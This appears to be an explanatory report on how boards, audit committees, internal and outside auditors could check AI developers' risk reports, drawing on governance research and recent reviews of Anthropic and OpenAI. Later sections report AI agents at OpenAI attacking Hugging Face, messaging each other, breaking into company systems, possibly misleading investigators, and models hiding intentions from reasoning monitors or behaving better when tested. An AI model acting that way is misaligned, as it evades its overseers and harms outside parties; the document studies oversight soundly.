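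| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |

The trust and the founders can together elect every director, so the public's votes normally do not affect the outcome, with two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their special share, its votes generally follow the public's. The special share also disappears if the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiration date.

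Anthropic's directors have the formal power to correct a risk report over the chief executive's objections, because the board has final authority over the company and the founders cannot use their 50.1% to vote out the directors whom the trust elects. But the board usually receives a risk report only after the chief executive has approved it, so the directors would have to notice a problem themselves and then decide to step in.

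Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to notice errors in the company's risk assessments that its directors miss. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy and works mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. The trust also has a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance). In October 2026 the four trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They have no financial stake in Anthropic, but none made a career in AI research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

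Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. On that reading, the employees' limited votes matter more than they appear to. Employees who distrusted a risk report could refuse to side with the founders, but they also own shares that a frightening report might make less valuable.

A trustee who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, and a rule against owning shares doesn't remove that reason. In August 2026 Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. There is no sign that the prospect of a job affected any decision. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, also chairs its board. A chair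 usually has a large say in the agenda, so an executive can influence which problems the directors discuss.

Nasdaq's rules add little protection because Anthropic counts as a "controlled company," which is exempt from the requirement to have a majority of independent directors. If its board stays independent, that will be because of its own charter and the trustees' choices.

### OpenAI's board and the crisis of 2023

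In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent had full legal control of the company and dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, and the board gave in (Fortune, 2026). Altman returned within days, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

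It is still unclear how far the dispute was about safety. Fortune writes that safety concerns were reportedly part of it, but a law firm that OpenAI later hired to investigate attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in a 2024 interview that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Her account comes from one side of a bitter dispute, but if it is right, Altman resembled the chief executive in Adams and Ferreira's model, who keeps quiet when the board is able to interfere.

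The crisis shows that directors' legal power is of little use when employees and investors can leave and take the company's value with them. Directors might still win a smaller dispute, because asking to change a paragraph in a system card would threaten far fewer people than dismissing a popular chief executive. They could also hire an outside expert or publish their disagreement, neither of which requires the staff's support.

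Since OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the directors of the company that runs the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to hold back a model. When the new structure took effect, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee and did not sit on the company's board. Nearly all of the foundation's other directors, including Altman, sat on both boards, so the foundation was not much of an outside check on the company.

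The committee could use its power over releases to demand a more accurate system card. Its leverage is greatest over models that OpenAI wants to sell. A threat to delay release would have achieved nothing for the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

### Founders with a majority of the votes

At several other developers, founders can replace any director who insists on a correction. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Elon Musk has long held a majority at SpaceX, which acquired his AI company, xAI, in 2026 and went public that June.

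Independent directors at these companies can still argue, and a founder may give in to avoid a public quarrel. Directors can also resign. An American listed company must disclose a director's resignation over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, so a resignation can warn readers that something may be wrong with a report. But a director can resign only once, and the founder then helps choose the replacement.

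Researchers know least about founder-controlled companies. Armstrong and colleagues left companies with a controlling shareholder or more than one class of shares out of their main sample, because the exchanges' rule did not apply to them. In that sample, adding independent directors improved the precision of profit forecasts less where insiders owned at least 20% of the shares. The best evidence that independent directors make companies more open therefore comes from companies whose founders had much less power than those of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX.

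## Audit committees and internal audit

A board that meets a few times a year cannot follow every part of a company closely, so it leaves the accounts to an audit committee, which typically has three or four members. The committee chooses and pays the outside auditor, and it can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It can question the auditor or a worried accountant without a manager present, whereas the full board usually includes the chief executive. Its members can also study one subject for years, though WorldCom's committee spent too little time on its work to do so.

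### Independence, expertise and standing

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act covers audit committee members' expertise as well as their independence. A company must disclose whether the committee includes a financial expert, which pushes companies to appoint one. No rule covers how seriously executives take a member who objects. A retired auditor may be independent and expert but still defer to a celebrated chief executive.

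Fewer restatements are linked more consistently to directors' financial expertise than to the audit committee's independence. *Audit Committee Characteristics and Restatements* (Abbott, Parker and Peters, 2004) compared 88 cases in which companies restated their annual results, without any allegation of fraud, with similar companies that had not restated. Restatements were less common where the committee was independent and active, and where at least one member had financial expertise. *Corporate Governance and Accounting Scandals* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2005) studied 159 companies that restated their earnings in 2000 or 2001. It found far fewer restatements where an independent director had a background in accounting or finance, but the committee's independence made no difference.

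A committee with an expert probably also finds more errors, so expertise may prevent more errors than these restatement counts suggest. But both studies cover years when companies could choose whether to appoint an expert, and careful companies may have been more likely to appoint one.

Later evidence suggests that expertise is not enough to stop deliberate misreporting. In *Audit Committee Financial Expertise and Earnings Management*, Badolato, Donelson and Ege (2013) studied 29,074 company-years of data on American companies from 2001 to 2008. They compared committee members with the chief executive and chief financial officer on seats on public company boards, seats on private company boards, and degrees from elite universities. They classed a committee as having high standing if its lead over the executives was larger than the median on all three measures.

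Regulators or shareholders alleged intentional misreporting in 2.8% of company-years. The rate was 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points lower where the audit committee had high standing, a reduction of 18% to 46%. But the committee needed both standing and expertise for this benefit, and expertise without standing did not reduce misreporting. Abnormal accruals, a noisier measure of misreporting, showed the same pattern.

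Audit committee members rarely expect to uncover a determined fraud themselves. Badolato and colleagues quote a committee chair from an earlier survey who called that "totally beyond the competency of any audit committee member." A strong committee more likely deters fraud, because managers have less reason to try a dubious entry if they expect members to understand it and refuse to back down. The researchers also repeated their test on restatements caused by honest errors and found no significant effect from combining expertise with standing. This fits the deterrence explanation and suggests that standing makes reports more honest but does not help managers who are sincerely wrong.

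Badolato and colleagues tested whether well-regarded people avoid companies that look likely to misreport. They found that a company's predicted risk of misreporting in one year did not explain how its audit committee's relative standing changed in the next. Their measure of standing is more questionable because it treats extra board seats as an advantage, whereas Beasley's study of fraud found less fraud where outside directors sat on fewer other boards. Directors with many seats may impress a chief executive but have too little time to read the accounts.

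Between 2001 and 2008, the average audit committee gained financial experts but lost standing relative to management. Companies needed more accountants, who tend to have less standing than former chief executives. The rules may have made some committees better informed but easier for management to ignore. The published version (Badolato and colleagues, 2014) presents the main result more cautiously than the draft, as an association between strong committees and less earnings management.

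### Friends of the chief executive

Some audit committee members are friends of the chief executive, and the legal tests of independence miss these ties. Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, used a database of business leaders' careers and memberships to find such ties at American listed companies from 2004 to 2008, after fully independent audit committees had become compulsory. CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014) puts the sample at about 2,000 companies. Almost 40% of them had committee members with social ties to the chief executive. On average, nearly half the members of those committees had such ties.

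The researchers distinguished between ties formed through shared work elsewhere, attending the same university, and belonging to the same club or charity. Only club and charity ties, which they treated as a sign of friendship, were associated with worse oversight. Companies whose committees had these ties had higher abnormal accruals and paid their outside auditors less, which suggests less thorough audits. Their auditors were less likely to report material weaknesses, or reported them late, and were less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail.

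Some of these signs have innocent explanations. A low fee may mean an easy audit, and a company with few reported weaknesses may have good controls. But good controls would not explain late reports or higher abnormal accruals. It is harder to tell whether friendship causes the problem. Bruynseels and Cardinaels suggest that chief executives who want to control their company's reporting may choose friends for the committee. The friendship would then partly result from a plan to misreport, but it would still be a useful warning to readers of the accounts.

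Bruynseels wants regulators to consider making companies publish these ties. The data used in the study would have cost an investor thousands of dollars.

### What good internal auditors add

Even an expert audit committee relies on people inside the company to learn what is happening there. A 2006 GAO report found that insiders such as managers or internal auditors had prompted 58% of the restatements it studied. Internal auditors work at the company all year and can compare a report with the records behind it, as WorldCom's team did when it uncovered the false entries.

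*Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (Ege, 2013) tested whether companies with better internal audit teams have less executive misconduct. Ege scored the teams at 617 companies between 2000 and 2009, using a confidential survey by the Institute of Internal Auditors. The score combined the auditors' experience, certifications and training with the team's size, its relationship with the audit committee, and whether the company used the team to train future managers. Misconduct meant a credible official or legal allegation that executives had deliberately broken the law, for example through accounting fraud or bribery.

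A company whose internal audit team scored one standard deviation above average was about 2.3 percentage points less likely to have misconduct in a given year, compared with an overall rate of 9.9%. In the full dissertation, Ege puts the reduction at 0.5 percentage points from a base of 1.6%. This base is lower because it is for a company that is average in every other respect. The proportional reductions are similar, at about 24% and 30%.

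When Ege separated internal auditors' competence from their objectivity, only competence was significantly linked to misconduct. After their misconduct came to light, companies also hired more experienced and better-certified internal auditors, but did not make the teams significantly more objective. Ege takes this as a sign that boards think competence works, though a company in trouble might also hire certified auditors to reassure regulators.

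Honest companies may choose better auditors, so the link does not prove that the auditors prevented anything. The weak result for objectivity may also reflect how hard objectivity is to measure. A survey can record whom the head of internal audit officially reports to, but the practice may be different. Ege quotes an audit committee member at a Nasdaq company who said that its internal audit director "technically" answered to the committee's chair but in reality "reports to the CEO."

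Other studies have produced mixed results. Ismael and Kamel, who measured earnings management that inflates income at British companies, also found that competence mattered more than independence. *Internal Audit Quality and Financial Reporting Quality* (2015) presents evidence that internal auditors need both qualities together, much as Badolato and colleagues concluded about expertise and standing on audit committees. By contrast, the initial results of *Internal audit function, board quality and financial reporting quality* showed higher abnormal accruals at Malaysian companies with better internal audit.

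### Auditors who soften bad news for the committee

Some managers interfere with internal auditors. FM magazine's *"Pervasive" pressure challenges internal audit's objectivity* (2015) reports on a survey of 494 heads of internal audit, in which more than half of those in North America said they had been told at least once to leave out or change an important finding. Nearly half had been ordered not to audit a high-risk area. The usual remedy is to have internal auditors report directly to the audit committee, which managers do not control.

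*Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk* (Norman, Rose and Rose, 2010) tested this remedy in an experiment with 172 experienced internal auditors. The researchers varied how much fraud risk a case contained and whether the auditors reported to management or to the audit committee. Auditors who reported to the committee rated the risk of fraud lower, the opposite of what reformers would hope for.

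The proposed explanation is that the auditors lowered their ratings because they saw more personal threats in reporting a high risk to the committee than in reporting it to management. Unlike a warning to a manager, which can remain a private conversation about something to fix, a warning to the committee may start an investigation, embarrass people the auditor sees every day, and turn out to be a false alarm. The committee may also have power over the auditor's job.

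Norman and colleagues also had auditors break the assessment into parts instead of making one overall judgment. This method appears to help outside auditors, but it did not help the internal auditors as expected. That makes sense if the internal auditors were afraid to write what they thought, rather than analyzing the case poorly.

The experiment compares two sets of ratings, and a lower rating is not always less accurate. Auditors reporting to managers might exaggerate risks to get things fixed. But the role of personal threats suggests that those reporting to the committee were protecting themselves. The study also used an invented case, so nobody's career was at stake.

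A later experiment had more mixed results. Hoos, Messier and colleagues (2018), in *An experimental investigation of the interaction effect of management training ground*, gave 79 experienced internal auditors a case in which management and the audit committee disagreed about a major investment. The researchers varied whom the auditors reported to and whether the company used internal audit as a training ground for managers. Without the training ground, the reporting line made no significant difference to the auditors' risk ratings. With it, auditors who reported to senior management gave ratings closer to what management wanted than those who reported to the committee, so reporting to the committee helped where auditors expected to become managers.

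But the auditors' final recommendations were more favorable to the investment when they went to the audit committee than when they went to management, which the researchers had not expected. Hoos and colleagues also describe a 2013 experiment by Rose, Rose and Norman, in which internal auditors were less objective when they hoped for senior management jobs. The auditors were also less objective when the audit committee had more power, so moving power from managers to directors may only change whom auditors try to please.

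A company could reduce the danger that auditors soften their ratings by not using internal audit as a route into management, and by fixing auditors' pay and terms before they begin an assessment. It could also send management and the committee the same written rating at the same time, so that neither receives a softer version. If the committee met the auditors privately every month, a high risk rating might seem less like an accusation. Only the first of these four measures has direct experimental support.

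### Internal audit for AI risk

*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers trying to build AI as capable as humans set up internal audit teams. Schuett mainly argues that part-time directors depend on managers who may play down a danger. A chief risk officer would report the size of the risk to the board, and the head of internal audit would advise the board on how far to trust that estimate. The audit team could also be a trusted contact for employees who want to raise concerns without revealing secrets outside the company.

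The team Schuett describes would start with a head and two full-time auditors, who would examine one part of the company's risk management at a time, typically for two to four weeks. They might recalculate a risk estimate, or ask an engineer to break a safety rule to see whether anyone notices. If managers refused them access, they could complain to the board. An outsider would review the team's work every two or three years.

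In a survey that Schuett cites, 86% of 51 experts agreed that AI developers should have an internal audit team, but their agreement doesn't show that such teams work. Schuett acknowledges that no study had tested internal audit at an AI developer, and that findings from other industries concern somewhat different benefits and may not carry over. A weak team could also give a false sense of security, though Schuett thought this unlikely.

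Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) develop the design in more detail in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide the work into three levels.

| Level | What auditors check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Findings go out of date quickly, and few people can do the work |
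| System | Whether access controls, monitoring and incident response work in daily use | Auditors cannot tell how dangerous the model is if the controls fail |
| Governance | Whether the right people make decisions with the right information, and whether public disclosures are accurate | Good procedures on paper can coexist with broken controls |

Checking a published risk report falls under governance, but auditors could not do it by reading policies and minutes alone. Gomez and colleagues point to the credit agency Equifax, which had a documented list of risks in 2017 but did not fix a known software flaw that hackers then used. Anthropic's unfiltered contractor platforms and OpenAI's unmonitored hacking tests were similar gaps. A system-level auditor might have found either gap without advanced knowledge of AI by listing every place where staff or contractors used the models, then checking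 which safeguards were on.

Such an auditor would need extensive access. Organization charts and written procedures describe what is supposed to happen, but auditors also need interviews, incident records and system logs to find out what does happen. Some of the material they need, including the models themselves, would be dangerous if stolen, so Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised sessions in secure rooms, with limits on time and on how much an auditor can view. OpenAI used similar limits when it let an outside group, Apollo Research, read some of its models' private reasoning. If a company withholds technical evidence, its auditors should say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

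Gomez and colleagues favor staffing internal audit with a permanent head who brings in outside specialists when needed. Employees can see sensitive material without taking it outside the company, and specialists add knowledge and credibility. A fully outsourced team would be quicker to set up but would know less about how the company works. Researchers borrowed from the safety team would understand the models but might check controls they had recently helped design. If they expected to return to their old jobs, they would also resemble the auditors in the experiments who hoped to become managers.

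Companies in other industries usually audit their riskiest activities once a year. AI developers may release several models in that time, so Gomez and colleagues suggest keeping the yearly cycle for governance and adding six-to-eight-week reviews after an incident or a sudden change. Software could also check some controls continuously. Anthropic took an early step toward this by using Claude to compare a draft risk report with internal records. But auditors then have to check the software too, and it is awkward to use a developer's own model to assess that developer.

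Both proposals would have the team report to the board. The reporting-line experiments suggest that developers should protect auditors from the board's displeasure as well as management's. They do not show that reporting to the board is a mistake, since a team under a chief executive who wants to release a model would also face pressure.

### Which developers have something similar

Schuett found in 2023 that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta described internal audit teams in their filings, as most public companies do, but that there was no public sign of such a team at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Alphabet's team could in principle audit DeepMind, but a team that checks accounts and ordinary business controls may never examine an estimate of catastrophic risk. By December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that anyone was checking whether developers as a whole followed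 their safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues' low grades for internal audit are consistent with this.

The EU's code of practice may change this. It requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for checking how well they manage severe risks, and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body. Companies choose who does the checking. An internal audit team would qualify, but a less independent arrangement might too.

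In 2025, an internal stress-testing team at Anthropic reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage, and the company published the review. This is the closest Anthropic has come to an internal audit of a risk report. As far as is publicly known, the team is part of the research staff, not an audit department under the board. Nasdaq requires Anthropic, as a listed company, to have an audit committee for its accounts, but no exchange rule requires a similar committee for its risk reports.

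OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the nearest equivalent to an audit committee for AI risk. When it began in May 2024, its members included company insiders such as the chief scientist and the head of security (Carrier Management, 2024). These insiders would have been judging practices they were partly responsible for. The committee is now part of the OpenAI Foundation's board and oversees safety practices across the company.

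The committee's power to hold back a model goes further than an audit committee's power over accounts. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware also require directors of OpenAI's business to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security. But the committee would still need its own source of information. A permanent audit team that reported to it could have asked why OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages in May or June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face in July.

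### Who could do the job

Schuett doubted that anyone had every quality the head of an internal audit team would need. Developers can hire experienced auditors and teach them about AI, or hire AI governance experts and teach them auditing. Professional auditors know how to get evidence from reluctant managers, but they may be used to looking for risks of lawsuits and bad publicity rather than mass casualties. AI experts would grasp the danger sooner but might not know how to handle a hostile executive. Schuett recommended a mixture of the two. Ege's results also suggest that a developer should not give up competence to appear neutral.

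Finding committee members may be harder for AI developers. A company looking for a financial expert can choose among thousands of retired auditors and finance chiefs who never worked for it. Far fewer people understand frontier models well, and many of them have worked for a developer or own shares in one. The OpenAI Foundation recently appointed Paul Christiano to its board and its safety committee. Christiano is a respected AI safety researcher who has advised the U.S. government's center for testing AI models. He also worked at OpenAI until 2021. That satisfies the three-year limit that stock exchanges have applied to former employees, but he may still have friends and loyalties there.

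Bruynseels and Cardinaels found that oversight was weaker when audit committee members shared clubs or charities with the chief executive, but not when they shared work history. This is somewhat reassuring about appointing former employees, although the study looked at members who had worked with the chief executive at another company, not at former employees of the company itself. Researchers in a small field also often become friends, so a rule against recent employment would miss some of the ties most likely to weaken oversight.

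A safety committee could pay outside advisers, as audit committees already can, so only one or two of its members would need to know enough about AI to choose the advisers and challenge their answers. University researchers and former government testers could fill some of those seats, as long as they do not depend on the developer for grants, computing power or their next job.

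## Outside auditors, and who chooses and pays them

An outside auditor usually depends for income on the company it checks. The company selects the auditor, pays the fee and can hire someone else the next year. An auditor may therefore lose a client by insisting on reporting bad news, or attract more clients by being known as lenient.

This arrangement is close to universal. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hires the auditor directly. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the choice of auditor from managers to the audit committee, but the company still pays. Three former SEC chairmen argued for requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

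The conflict can distort reports even when no one takes a bribe. Duflo and colleagues cite researchers who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. They also describe a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

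### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence on what happens when companies lose control of their auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit since 1996. An auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

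The plants chose and paid their own auditors, and plants, auditors and regulators all told Duflo and colleagues that the results were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and a plant that filed no audit could lose its water and electricity. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant should have cost about 40,000, so auditors were apparently skipping some of the measurements.

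The researchers ran a two-year experiment with the regulator, starting in 2009. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A common fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
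- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not where they would happen.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

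The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the auditor's readings with the repeat readings:

gap for one pollutant = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

accuracy score = (average gap for water pollutants + average gap for air pollutants) / 2

Each score is the auditor's reading minus the repeat reading, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much readings normally vary), which makes different pollutants comparable. A score of zero means the readings match. For biochemical oxygen demand, a water pollutant measure that indicates how much oxygen the waste will use up in a river, the limit is 30 milligrams per liter and the standard deviation was about 203. If an auditor reports 28 and the repeat reading is 130, the score is −102/203, or about −0.5.

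### More accurate reports and less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. The auditors had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant complies without looking suspiciously clean, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

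The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Under the old system, auditors' readings averaged 0.30 standard deviations below the repeat readings, and the new system removed nearly 70% of that gap. Some false reporting continued under the new system, with auditors placing 39% of particle readings just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and a given firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The result is therefore not explained by better auditors joining the new system. These firms knew how to measure pollution, but under the old system they had little reason to do it or to report what they found.

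About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution at plants under the new system averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. An accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. In over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened to close it or cut off its power. It did so in less than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over a limit.

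The average reduction in pollution depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although Duflo and colleagues had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine. The effect on the auditors' reports is therefore better established than the size of the pollution reduction.

### Four changes made together

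The researchers introduced random assignment, the common fund and repeat measurements together, so the experiment cannot show how much each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or split the money with the plant. Auditors could still win future clients by being known for leniency if they were not randomly assigned. And if they were randomly assigned but had no set fee, they might not be paid enough to do the work.

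Paying auditors for accuracy began a year after the other changes, which allows a rough test of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because something else might have changed at the same time. Tentative evidence also suggests that repeat measurements help on their own. Auditors working under the old system reported more accurate readings after they learned that someone had remeasured one of their plants.

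The researchers estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 extra per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, though they call these figures far from definitive. Two years may be too short to show how people would adapt. For example, the engineering colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues also suggest longer assignments where auditors need a lot of time to get to know a client, as financial auditors do when learning a client's books.

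### Inspecting auditors and replacing them with machines

American financial audits have a check similar to Gujarat's repeat measurements. Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board select some of each accounting firm's audits and look for work that the firm skipped or did badly. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that after inspectors identified more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm gave more clients an adverse opinion on their controls.

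The increase in adverse opinions included clients whose accounts contained misstatements at the time, and who therefore deserved them. This suggests that the audit firms weren't just condemning more clients indiscriminately to please inspectors. Fees also rose, which suggests that the firms were doing more work. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat because the inspection results weren't assigned at random, although DeFond and Lennox allowed for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in a given year. Their result is encouraging because the clients still chose and paid the auditors.

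Another option is to automate the measurement. Local governments in China had an interest in reporting clean air, and the central government began replacing their readings with automatic monitoring. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported pollution just before and just after each city switched. Reported levels of PM10, particles small enough to inhale, rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. Cities switched on different days, so a real increase in pollution is unlikely to explain the rise.

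The underreporting had been worse in poorer cities and in cities with dirtier air. After the switch, people searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests that the false figures had kept some of them from protecting themselves.

Many facts in a developer's risk report, such as whether a filter is on, are simpler to check than the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI, which no instrument can measure. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off on its contractor platforms for almost a year. Software that sent every filter's status directly to an outside auditor could have exposed the gap much sooner, if Anthropic had connected every platform to it.

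### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Outside checks of AI developers' risk reports are new, and the nonprofit METR has done several of the most detailed ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's conclusion that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave the reviewers the full report, a draft of its own stress-testing team's review and samples of test data. It also responded to a list of assumptions the reviewers wanted to rely on, including the assumption that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

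The reviewers asked to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's responses, to check whether their accounts matched. They completed only one interview before publishing, and they found no substantial inconsistency in it. They could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power it had used for the newer models.

One of their questions led to a correction. Models like Claude write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalizes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still having them. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Nothing suggests that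 the first answer was a lie, so repeated questions from outside can evidently correct sincere mistakes as well as discourage dishonesty.

METR still disagreed with part of the final argument. Anthropic had reasoned that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its intentions during complex tasks. The reviewers thought the model might not need to write anything down to pursue a simple bad goal, or to notice that it was being tested and behave better. They did not think this created a significant risk, because the model's abilities were limited, and they agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion. Over successive drafts, the number of problems they listed fell from 23 (six significant) to 12 (three significant).

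In March 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It again agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" and again doubted that Anthropic's tests would reveal bad behavior if the model knew it was being tested. The tests had also missed some minor misbehavior, which made the reviewers suspect there was more. They were more confident in the conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That record makes it less likely that the model has dramatic abilities nobody has noticed, though it is little evidence about rare catastrophes.

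METR's May 2026 review was the most critical. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether models could automate research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, but the reviewers considered the survey too small and too crudely worded to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." The reviewers would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk was very low based on its evidence alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence, including their own tests of the model.

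After both 2026 reviews, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public reports, and each time it published a second review covering the planned changes. In all three cases METR criticized the argument but accepted the rating, so the reviews improved Anthropic's published reasoning more than they changed its estimate of the risk. The worst known error in the February report, the missing filters, was outside the section METR reviewed in May.

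### A report that companies could leave silently

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers four developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. The evaluators assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down.

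OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months later. The evaluators had publicly warned in their report that agents inside these companies might act without permission and get around controls. The attack differed slightly from what the evaluators had described, since it grew out of tests that OpenAI had started itself.

The companies had no right to approve the text of the 2026 report. They received a draft a week in advance, and the evaluators made only minor edits in response. METR considered this lack of approval rights an improvement on earlier agreements. For the October 2025 review, a nondisclosure agreement had let Anthropic inspect the text before publication, although Anthropic made no changes.

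Each company could also have withdrawn without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its confidential information. An American listed company, by contrast, must disclose when its auditor resigns or is dismissed, and whether the two had disagreed. The right to withdraw secretly makes the published results harder to interpret. If companies that expect bad findings are more likely to withdraw, the ones that remain will look safer than the industry as a whole.

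Companies could also remove or anonymize their confidential information, and the evaluators disclosed this only when they thought it highly relevant to their conclusions. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it avoided drawing attention to differences between companies. These compromises all favored the companies, though they probably did not reverse any conclusion.

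### Six days inside OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms:

- **People and time:** Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, spread over three visits.
- **Scope:** OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 through July 13. It excluded the agents' earlier misbehavior in training, their later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and the way it had handled the incident.
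- **Access:** The investigators received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers.
- **Payment:** They took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any confidential information except a general description of the terms. It also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

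The three investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, which were far too long for three people to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found errors in the agents' work and could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

At first OpenAI provided only about 285 selected records. After the investigators complained about gaps, it supplied a much more complete set for their third visit. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) quotes Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened then "shifted greatly." If the investigation had ended after the two days originally planned, the same honest and capable people would have published a less accurate account.

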